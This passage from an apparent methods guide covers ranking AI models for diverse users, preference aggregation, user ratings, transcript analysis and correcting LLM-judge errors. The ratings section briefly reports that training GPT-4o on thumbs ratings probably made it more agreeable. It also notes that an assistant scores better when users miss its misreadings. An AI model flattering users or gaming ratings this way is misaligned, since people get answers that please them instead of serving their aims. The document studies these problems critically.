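| 2 | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

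For any two assistants, 60% of users in each population prefer the one earlier in the alphabet, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks them a, b, c, d, e, f in both populations. Trying only the top three works well in Population 2, where everyone's favourite is a, b or c, but 40% of users in Population 1 like those three least.

An evaluator can tell the two populations apart by comparing two votes from each person. In Population 1, everyone who prefers f to a also prefers e to b, while in Population 2, nobody who prefers f to a also prefers e to b. Pooled votes can't reveal this difference, however many are collected, so an evaluator should record which votes came from the same person, even if the names are removed.

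### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that a ranking should meet a condition called *local stability*. For a top-k list W,

share of users who prefer x to everything in W ≤ 1/k, for every assistant x outside W

A ranking is locally stable if this holds for its top one, top two and so on down the list. In Population 1, the top three fail because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which exceeds the limit of 33%. The top two pass because the limit there is 50%. Moving f to third place would fix this, because every user would then have their favourite in the top three.

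The researchers find such a ranking by building each top-k list in rounds. The first round fills about half the places. It sets up a lottery over possible lists, weighted so that no outside assistant has too large a following, and picks the list that leaves the fewest users dissatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if they like the best assistant on that list at least as much as the best one on roughly a quarter of the lists in the lottery. Each later round sets the satisfied users aside and fills about half the remaining places for everyone else. At most about a quarter of the users in a round go on to the next, so later places go to the favourites of smaller and smaller minorities. To produce a full ranking, the method makes lists of one, two, four, eight and more assistants, doubling each time, and joins them end to end without repeats. A simpler version adds one assistant per round.

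The mathematical guarantee is weak. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that each list stays within about 16 times the 1/k limit, and joining the lists raises the bound to about 64 times. But 64/k is more than 100% for any list of fewer than 64 assistants, so the proof guarantees nothing for a ranking of 20. The method also needs many comparisons from each user and chooses which pair to show next, so the researchers couldn't run it on votes LMArena had already collected.

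They tested the new method on simulated users. They computed a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of LMArena's 20 highest-ranked models for each of its 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user got a random variation on one category's ranking, with more users for the larger categories. When users' rankings stayed very close to their category's, the standard ranking broke the stability rule for lists of the top four and top five models. When they stayed fairly close, it broke the rule only for the top five, where more than a fifth of users preferred one excluded model to everything on the list. When they varied widely, it passed every test. Both versions of the new method passed at all three levels of variation.

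These users were models of prompt categories, not observed individuals. A real person who asks about both code and recipes would belong to two categories, while two programmers who want quite different things would look nearly identical. The test shows that the standard ranking can fail if people's preferences depend on the subject of their prompts, but not that a fifth of LMArena's visitors were badly served.

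Even perfect local stability gives little protection to a group as small as the experts in the opening example. If 5% of users all have the same favourite assistant, the rule guarantees it a place only in the top 21, because 1/k first falls below 5% at k = 21. The rule also ignores how much worse off those users are with the other assistants.

### Other ways to choose for a mixed population

Other researchers have proposed remedies that need different information and make different promises.

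| Remedy | Needs, besides the votes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery: a random mixture of assistants | Nothing | No rival beats the mixture more than half the time across all users |
| Robust lottery: a mixture that protects named groups | Each voter's group | The worst result in any named group is as good as one mixture can make it |
| Portfolio: a small set of assistants | A standard for what counts as suiting a user | A chosen share of users has at least one suitable option |
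| Separate rankings by prompt or topic | The text of each prompt | None |

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, explain the first two. Let Mᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons that assistant i wins against j, minus the share it loses. A *maximal lottery* is the set of probabilities p that maximises the worst result against any rival mixture q:

max over p of (min over q of pᵀMq)

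If three assistants beat one another in a circle by equal margins, as in rock, paper, scissors, the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third, which is more sensible than forcing them into an order. But it gives a probability of 1 to an assistant that beats every rival, so it always picks a in both of Haghtalab and colleagues' populations. It also always picks A in the opening example, so the experts are no better off.

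A *robust lottery* looks at the worst result in each named group. If the groups are ordinary users and experts, it picks A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. We can count a draw between identical assistants as half a win. Then

experts, against B: 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 50% = 42.5%

ordinary users, against A: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 40% = 42.5%

With A alone, the experts' figure would be 20%. This version ignores that there are 19 ordinary users for every expert. Khalaf and colleagues also offer a milder version that protects only against limited changes in the size of each group. If it allows for experts making up at most 15% of voters, A still gets a probability of 1, because B needs experts to make up more than 25%.

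When LMArena votes were grouped by prompt language, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided the probability among four models, which raised the win rate for the worst-served language group and modestly lowered it for the best-served ones. A product that can identify a user's group can do better than either lottery by giving experts B.

A *portfolio* suits an organisation that can offer people a choice. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 LMArena votes and found that six well-chosen models covered twice as many votes as the overall top six. They also found five rankings that together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for one overall ranking. The data doesn't identify voters, so they treated every vote as a separate user, which makes the second result look better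 than it is. Even if every vote were random, a ranking with wide gaps between models and its reverse would together cover all the votes. It would be fairer to choose the rankings using some of each person's votes and test them on the rest.

### Rankings by prompt and by topic

An evaluator can group requests instead of people. In February 2026, Arena released Max, a service that sends each prompt to the model it rates as most capable of handling that prompt. Routing by prompt helps when the prompt shows what the person wants, but an expert and a novice may type the same question and want different answers.

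The simulations by Fradkin and colleagues suggest that this limitation is serious. When a system chose the best answer for the prompt from those of ten models, it won 54% of comparisons with the best single model, against the 65% reported earlier for a system that also used information about the user's tastes. When it had to choose a model from the prompt alone, it won 50%, which is no improvement. Most of the predicted gain came from the information about the user, although a newer service such as Max may choose better.

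Users can also choose which topics should count. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 LMArena judgements into 53 middle-sized topics and built a tool that lets people weight them. The weights matter because the original mix is uneven and includes many prompts that a hospital choosing an assistant, for example, has little reason to count. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI. More than 1,000 were only greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Another 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

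Ten people tried the tool in a small qualitative study. The study found that the tool helped them read rankings more critically, but it couldn't show whether they chose better assistants. Narrow topics also contain fewer votes. As the researchers divided the prompts into more clusters, the chance that two models' score ranges overlapped rose almost in proportion to the number of clusters.

### What Arena publishes about experts

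Arena's expert ranking comes closest to a separate result for expert users. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* explains that a language model checks each prompt for expert-style reasoning, and about 5.5% of prompts qualify. Another model sorts prompts into 23 occupational fields, and the eight largest have their own rankings. In a March 2026 guide, Arena still described both kinds of filter and a column showing the range of ranks each model might hold. On 22 November 2026, the general text ranking at Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, and its software ranking used 3,086,586 votes.

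The expert ranking separates models more sharply than the general one. The top 30 models' scores spanned 84 points on expert prompts, compared with an average of 56 in equally large random samples of votes from all prompts. But the expert ranking's margins of error are wide. When it began, they were 12 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36 for one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its ranking of all-round models, LMArena weighted eight fields equally and left out the other 15 because giving small fields more weight would have made the results too variable.

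A label based on the prompt is also a poor guide to who wrote it. One published example of an expert prompt is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it proves that Nash equilibria exist, which could easily be a student's homework. The child-welfare statistician's one-line request for a regression might not be labeled expert. Expert prompts are also harder, so a model that does better on them may be better at hard questions but no better at serving experts' unstated aims.

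Scale Labs used better information about its users. It took their latest job titles from their CVs, had a language model sort the titles into 12 professions, and analysed 108,176 prompts with side-by-side comparisons from May 2024 to November 2025. But a job title doesn't show whether someone is an expert in the specific task. It would be more useful to ask users, before they see the answers, whether they could do the task themselves.

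### When the votes train the assistant

Developers also use pairwise preferences to train assistants, so an assistant can fail to learn what a small group wants if that group's preferences are lost among everyone else's votes. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer fits one reward model to many people's choices and trains the assistant on its scores. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model but has the same problem when users differ.

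*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three equally common types of user. The table below shows how each type values summaries of different lengths. The last two rows follow from the paper's numbers.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
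| Comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but wins the most comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers an answer by 1 point chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 3 points chooses it 95% of the time. Tripling the strength of a preference therefore has much less than triple the effect on choices. Type 1 chooses medium over long only 5% of the time, but the other two types do so 73% of the time, so medium is chosen just over half the time on average. DPO would therefore favour medium summaries, even with unlimited data.

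Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They define *distortion* as the best average value that any assistant could achieve, divided by the average value that the trained assistant does achieve, in the worst possible population. If each user contributes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

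Values run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 1, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. At β = 5, they do so about 99% of the time, and the limit is 2.5, so users may get only about 40% of the best possible average value. The limit rises as choices become more reliable because someone who nearly always picks the better answer gives little sign of how much better it is.

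RLHF can do worse than this limit. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers require the trained assistant to stay close to the original model, as they usually do. Nash learning from human feedback, a method based on maximal lotteries, achieves the limit exactly. All these figures describe populations constructed to produce high distortion, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

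The assistant with the best average result across all users could still serve experts badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group the developer names in advance, including overlapping groups. Its method learns one assistant that can respond differently depending on the user's groups. The number of votes required grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If that group makes up 5% of users, the method needs about 20 times as many votes in total as it would need to reach the same precision for the whole population.

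Brodkey and colleagues tried this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served group, the best fixed choice would have been worth 28% more than what Nash learning provided and 8% more than what their method did. Coffee drinkers' tastes are much simpler than a statistician's requirements, but the test measured value directly, from ratings the method had no access to.

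### The case for averages

An agency that can afford only one assistant has to make one choice, and the average counts everyone equally. Shirali and colleagues add a technical argument for the average. Votes show only how much more someone values one answer than another. Adding ten points to all of one person's values would not change their votes or which answer has the highest average, but it could change who counts as worst off and therefore which answer best protects the worst-off person. This objection doesn't apply to the largest regret, because such a shift leaves it unchanged.

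Small groups also give noisy results, as the experts' ten votes did in the opening example. An evaluator who checks enough groups will find differences that are only due to chance. If an assistant served people equally well on all 53 of Jung and colleagues' topics, testing each topic separately at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false gaps on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 93%. To reduce that chance to about 5%, each confidence interval would have to be roughly 1.7 times as wide.

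These are good reasons to report an average, but not to report only an average. Choosing a few groups in advance limits the number of false gaps, and recruiting extra people from small groups reduces the noise. A single choice for everyone is also less necessary when a product can adapt to its users. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that someone may be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If 60% of people favour the more popular option on each, and the three preferences are independent, a product that always follows the majority suits only 22% of people on all three.

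### A reporting template

The following report uses invented figures for one assistant. The evaluator recruited 100 experts and 300 other users, and each judged ten answers to their own tasks. The measure is the share of first answers that people would use unchanged.

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with experts weighted to 5% of users | 81% | 78–83% |
| Experts (named in advance) | 55% | 50–60% |
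| Other users (named in advance) | 82% | 80–84% |
| Gap between the two groups | 27 points | 21–33 points |
| Worst-served tenth of users | 50% | 42–58% |

A random sample of 400 people would have included about 20 experts, with a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points on their result instead of 5. Recruiting more experts means the overall mean has to be weighted. Without weighting, it would be 75%. The intervals assume the same similarity among each person's tasks (ρ = 0.2) as the earlier calculation of how many experts a study needs.

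The evaluator should list the groups and the criteria for belonging to them before collecting any results. If a group is too small for a precise estimate, the evaluator should still keep its row in the table, with its wide interval, because leaving it out suggests that there was nothing to find. When comparing two assistants, the evaluator should also state how large a group would have to be to change which one is chosen. In the opening example, this threshold was 25% for the experts.

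Reporting results for the worst-served tenth of users can reveal people nobody thought to single out, but it can easily exaggerate how badly they are served. If every user would accept 80% of answers in the long run and each judged eight, the tenth with the lowest scores would appear to accept only 54%, purely by chance. The 50% in the table therefore comes from the held-out method used earlier for regret, which uses half of each person's tasks to pick the worst-served tenth and the other half to measure their acceptance rate. That figure is probably too high. Using all ten tasks for both steps would give about 31%, which is too low, so a careful report would give both figures.

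If most of the worst-served tenth of users share a trait, such as working with old records, that is a reason to name them as a group in the next study. The evaluator should then test for the gap in new people, because the evaluator used the first sample to identify the group and can't also use it to confirm the gap.

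## Checking ratings, usage logs and automated judges

A study like the one behind that reporting template is expensive. Its 400 participants would each record their aims for ten tasks. At 15 minutes a task, that takes 1,000 hours before anyone judges an answer. Developers already have huge numbers of conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or a satisfaction score, and a language model can read the transcripts of the rest. These signals cost almost nothing, arrive within minutes and cover people who would never join a study. According to Pipeline Mag's *The AI Feature That Helped Most Got Rated Least Helpful* (2026), an AI-written trade article, 32 of 40 products with generative AI features collected user feedback, most often as thumbs ratings.

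Ratings, usage logs and automated judges don't directly measure whether an answer served the user's aim. They can still be useful if the evaluator collects users' recorded aims for a small random sample of answers, has experts judge those answers against the aims, and checks how often each signal agrees with the experts.

### Ratings given straight after an answer

An assistant that asks about the user's purpose before it starts should misread fewer people, but it also gives them more work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft, October 2026) tested how this affects ratings. In the study, 297 adults in the United States each wrote two briefs with an assistant based on GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a client company.

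For the first brief, all participants had the same chat window and document, and a random half also had extra panels. After a participant typed a request, one panel prompted them for the message, the reader, what the reader should do, the main objective and the scope. A second panel offered ways to break the task down. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

| Measure, first brief | Effect of the panels | 95% interval |
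|---|---|---|
| Quality of the brief (1–4) | +0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| How helpful the AI seemed (1–5) | −0.34 | −0.51 to −0.17 |
| How much control people felt (1–5) | −0.25 | −0.49 to −0.02 |
| Workload (1–10) | +0.75 | 0.38 to 1.11 |

Quality improved by 0.29 standard deviations on the first brief and 0.21 on the second. If scores follow a bell curve, a random brief written with the panels would score higher than a random brief written without them about 58% of the time. The advantage is small, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

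A language model scored the briefs, so the result could have reflected the model's biases. Layout affected its scores in the first attempt, and people who had used the panels produced more headings, so the researchers removed the formatting and scored everything again. They also had people rate some of the briefs. On the 107 briefs scored by both, the advantage on the first brief was 0.44 points in the human ratings and 0.07 in the model's. The human raters saw the original formatting, which may explain part of the difference, but the advantage clearly doesn't depend on the model.

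The participants' ratings weren't necessarily wrong. The panels raised the average time on the first brief from 16 to 28 minutes, and someone who cares little about a slightly better brief could reasonably call that unhelpful. Nobody tried both versions on the same brief, so participants couldn't know what they had gained from the extra time. Their ratings probably reflect both the quality of the brief and the effort it took, so a developer who reads them as a measure of quality alone would remove the panels.

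### Would experts rate differently?

Kewenig and colleagues could not separate the effects by experience. About 29% of their participants had a postgraduate degree, but the study didn't require knowledge of city planning or consulting. The clients were fictional, so participants had no aim of their own for the assistant to misread. On the second brief, 40% of participants pasted in much of the task's wording as a prompt.

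An expert with a real task has already worked out the purpose and structure, so they might gain less from such panels and find them more irritating. But an expert can also answer the questions faster and is more likely to notice when the result is better. One participant in the study struggled to choose between goals such as persuading the reader and appealing to their emotions, a choice a practised writer would make easily.

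Expertise doesn't guarantee accurate ratings. Kewenig and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Experts may also rate an answer highly because they have adopted its aim, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial often did. Ratings could therefore err in different directions for experts and other users, and an evaluator has to measure the error for each group.

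Here is how that might work for thumbs. Suppose a sample with recorded aims shows that experts give a thumbs-up to 90% of the answers that serve their aim and 70% of those that misread it. A new version of the assistant reduces misread answers from 30% to 20%. The share of thumbs-ups rises only from 84% to 86%:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

If the new version does this by asking a question first, and the question lowers the chance of a thumbs-up by three percentage points on every answer, the overall thumbs-up rate falls to 83%. The developer would then reject a version that misreads a third fewer requests.

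Training on ratings can make the problem worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. In an explanation quoted by Pipeline Mag, the company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and thought this had probably made the model more agreeable.

A rating collected a week or two later should be more informative, because the evaluator can ask whether the expert used the answer, what they had to change, and whether it did what they had wanted. Fewer people will reply, so it is worth paying a random sample of experts to reply instead of relying on whoever responds.

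### Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code

Transcripts contain much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. They also provide the largest body of evidence on whether experts get less from an assistant than other people do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to classify about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

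Claude rated each user's expertise on five levels, from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating measured expertise in the task rather than the user's job, so an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert.

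Claude also judged whether the person had done what they set out to do. *Verified success* required Claude to judge that they had, plus at least one concrete sign, such as passing tests, a matching change saved to the project's history, or the user saying it had worked.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate level and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
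| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

These rates come from comparing sessions of the same kind, estimated value, month and subject, with users in the same broad type of occupation. Novices also abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates.

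This is good evidence against the simple claim that experts are worse served than other users. If experts' unstated standards made Claude Code less useful to them overall, we would expect success rates to fall at the top of the scale, and they don't. Occupation made little difference. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs.

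### What the transcripts leave out

The researchers couldn't observe what happened to the work afterwards or ask users whether they had got what they wanted. A model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings may have influenced each other. Users have fewer occasions to look confused when a session goes well, and even a capable user may start to sound like a novice when it goes badly.

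Experts may also leave more evidence of success. Suppose novices and experts both succeed in 60% of sessions, but hard signs of success appear in a quarter of the novices' successes and half of the experts'. Verified success would then be 15% for novices and 30% for experts, close to the published figures, even though the assistant served both groups equally well. Anthropic raises a similar possibility for managers, who had the highest verified success of any occupation and may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for. But experts also did better on partial success, which doesn't need a hard sign, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

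A more serious problem for studying unstated aims is that an answer that misreads the user's aim can count as a verified success. If the child-welfare statistician's assistant mistakenly fits the model to every past call, the program still runs, its tests pass and the statistician saves it to the project. If the statistician had noticed the error and objected, that would have counted as a sign of failure, so an assistant scores better when users don't notice that it has misread them.

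For misreadings to bring the experts' success rate down to the novices', more than half of the experts' verified successes would have to be misread, and none of the novices'. Maintainers in the merge study would have rejected about 42% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, but there is no obvious reason why this would happen only to experts.

Experts probably succeed more often than novices with this tool, but that doesn't show whether they lose more when it misreads them. Experts give clearer directions and catch more mistakes, so an assistant could be worse at inferring their unstated aims than novices' and still finish more of their work. Measuring that loss would require a full-information comparison.

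A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of users, before a session starts, what the work is for and whether they could do it themselves. Two weeks later, the developer could send them a short message asking whether they still use the result. Anthropic notes that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably, but users can tell whether the result was useful to them without reading the whole transcript.

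### How automated judges differ from users

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades answers or reads transcripts in place of a person, as Claude did in Anthropic's analysis. The best recent comparison of LLM judges with users who brought their own tasks comes from data science. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people upload a data set and a question, receive two complete analyses from unnamed models, and choose the better one. The site collected 2,038 votes from 779 users in four months.

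The researchers then gave 500 of these pairs to three LLM judges. Each judge agreed with the user on 66–67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between each judge's ranking of the 12 competing models and the users' ranking was between 0.46 and 0.64.

| Preferred the analysis with | Users | Average of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
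| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More files produced | 64.9% | 71.7% |

In their explanations, the judges put more weight on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, while the judges chose it in 68–78%. This seems to support the idea that charts swayed users.

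But the judges had decided which report was more correct, so it is not surprising that they usually preferred it. With 37 pairs, the users' figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%, which includes an even split. Sun and colleagues don't report how expert the users were or what they wanted the analysis for. Someone preparing a talk may need the charts, whereas our statistician wants code and a page of notes. Recording each user's aim would show whether the user or the judge chose better in each case.

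Agreement of 66% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two users would agree about the same pair. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. An LLM judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. That comparison used just ten pairs, but it shows why an evaluator needs a second human opinion on at least some answers.

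Automated judges do well when they are given written criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts wrote the criteria, and two experts and several models then decided whether each answer met them. Two of the models agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other (about 0.60 and 0.59, after allowing for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

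A judge reading ordinary transcripts has no such list. It has to infer the user's aim from the same request the assistant saw, and it may well make the same mistake. For example, a judge based on one of the models that got the child-welfare task wrong might also approve the wrong regression. Experts leave out requirements that only specialists would expect, so a judge without the list may miss a larger share of misread requests when the users are experts.

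Long transcripts are another reason to expect uneven errors. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) quotes an earlier analysis of three judges that read the records of web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of all runs, but 18–48% among the longest third. Length alone may not have caused the drop, since long runs differ in other ways. In Claude Code, each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice, so a judge with this weakness could miss many of the experts' successes.

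### Correcting for what a judge misses

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for them. Here the judge's job is to flag misread answers. Its *sensitivity* is the share of misread answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers that it leaves alone. The flags include the misread answers it catches and the good answers it flags by mistake:

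flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this formula for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of the answers given to ordinary users and 12% of those given to experts, with a specificity of 95% for both. It catches 60% of ordinary users' misread answers but only 30% of experts'. These rates are invented. The true rates are then

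ordinary users: (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.55 = 13%

experts: (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%

The same result in counts shows where the missing failures are.

| Per 1,000 answers | Ordinary users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | 127 | 280 |
| Misread and flagged | 76 | 84 |
| Good but flagged | 44 | 36 |
| All flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Misread and not flagged | 51 | 196 |

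A dashboard would show the two groups receiving equal service, even though the assistant misreads experts more than twice as often as ordinary users. The raw rate for ordinary users is nearly right only because the judge's false positives and false negatives almost cancel out.

Using one correction for everybody still hides the difference between the two groups. If experts receive 5% of the answers, the judge's sensitivity over all misread answers is about 57%, and the formula gives 13.5% for both groups.

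### When a shared correction gives the wrong answer

A shared correction can even reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models rather than two groups of users, but the arithmetic is the same. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Correcting each model separately avoided this confident error, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

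That interval is so wide because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. When the judge is little better than guessing, this number is close to zero, so dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the flagged rate. In our example, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate shifts the estimate by about two points for ordinary users and four for experts.

A high overall score for an automated judge doesn't show that it is equally accurate on every kind of prompt. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) examined an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in answers to six kinds of prompt. Its overall F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, was 0.92 out of 1. But it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the acceptable answers to one kind of prompt and 33.3% of those to another. With only 48 answers for each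 kind of prompt, that spread could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and the reference labels came from another language model instead of people. When Crayton applied a separate correction to each of two prompts, the estimated difference between them was 3 points, with an interval from −15 to 20.

Very small samples can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one set of corrections relied on a specificity estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The formula works much better with an accurate judge and a reasonable number of labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar. The researchers had checked it on 164 pairs, where its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%, but they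 still had to assume that those rates held for all the other pairs.

### When the small sample is enough

The hand-checked sample may give a better answer by itself than the corrected judge does. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate among n logged answers, t is the true rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. The sample that experts check by hand contains m₁ misread answers and m₀ good ones.

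Suppose the judge has assessed 10,000 answers given to experts, and experts have checked a random 100 of them and found 28 misread. Those 100 answers alone give a rate of 28%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Correcting the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 gives the same rate, but with a margin of about 24 points. The corrected estimate is less precise because the formula uses the sample only to estimate the judge's accuracy, and doesn't use the share of misread answers in the sample.

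When the checked answers are a random sample of the group, a simpler calculation makes better use of them:

true rate = flagged rate in all answers + (misread share − flagged share) in the sample

If the judge flags 12% of all experts' answers, and in the sample it flagged 10% while the experts found 28% misread, the estimate is 12 + (28 − 10), or 30%. This needs no assumption about the judge's error rates. With a judge as poor as ours, the margin of error stays at about 9 points, so using the judge doesn't help. A judge that caught 90% of misread answers and flagged only 2% of good ones would cut the margin to about 4 points. Reaching that margin without a judge would take nearly five times as many checked answers.

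Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits of this kind as the default, using a more general version of the calculation. The evaluator can check some answers more often than others, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection and the calculation gives more weight to those with a lower chance. In their simulated comparison of four agents, applying one correction to all four was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. The audits kept the average error for each agent below 0.3 points. They designed the simulation to make the judge's errors depend on what the agents did, so a shared correction would do better where errors are more similar across agents.

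The earlier formula is still useful when the checked answers are not a random sample, for example because the evaluator added known misreadings to have enough of them. It then depends on the judge catching planted misreadings at the same rate as real ones.

### Validating a judge for each group

Many evaluators skip most of these checks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) identifies the lack of bias testing as the most significant gap in how researchers validate LLM judges in healthcare. About 12% of the studies it covers didn't describe the qualifications of the people who checked the judge. The steps below adapt the advice of Crayton, Fiedler, and Ameur and colleagues to groups of users.

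1. Put people into groups by asking them, before they see an answer, whether they could do the task themselves, not by having the judge rate their expertise.
2. Draw a random sample of answers from each group, including answers that the judge didn't flag. A sample of flagged answers can show how many flags are wrong but not how many misreadings the judge missed.
3. Record each person's aim before they see the answer, then have an expert judge the answer against it without seeing the judge's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed that verdict, which the researchers acknowledge could have pulled the labels towards it.
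4. Ask a second expert to judge some of the same answers, to show how much agreement is realistic.
5. Run the judge exactly as it runs on the logs, then again with the recorded aim in its prompt. If it catches 30% of experts' misread answers the first time and 80% the second, it mainly lacks the aim. If it catches 35% the second time, it probably doesn't know the subject well enough, and a stronger judge may help.
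6. For each group, count the misread answers that the judge caught and missed, and the good answers that it flagged and left alone. Report sensitivity and specificity with their intervals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 30% sensitivity, the evaluator needs about 40 misread answers from each group. At the rates in the example, that means checking roughly 140 answers given to experts and 315 given to ordinary users.
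7. Keep planted or unusually difficult answers in a separate set. Crayton's scorer had an F1 score of 0.67 on a sample chosen to be difficult and 0.92 on a balanced one, so mixing the two would have misrepresented both.
8. Estimate the true rate for each group, and the gap between groups, from the random samples. If the judge is poor for one group, report the hand-checked figure for that group and leave the judge out.
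9. Check again whenever the assistant, the judge or the judge's prompt changes. A new assistant may misread people in ways that the judge has never had to catch.
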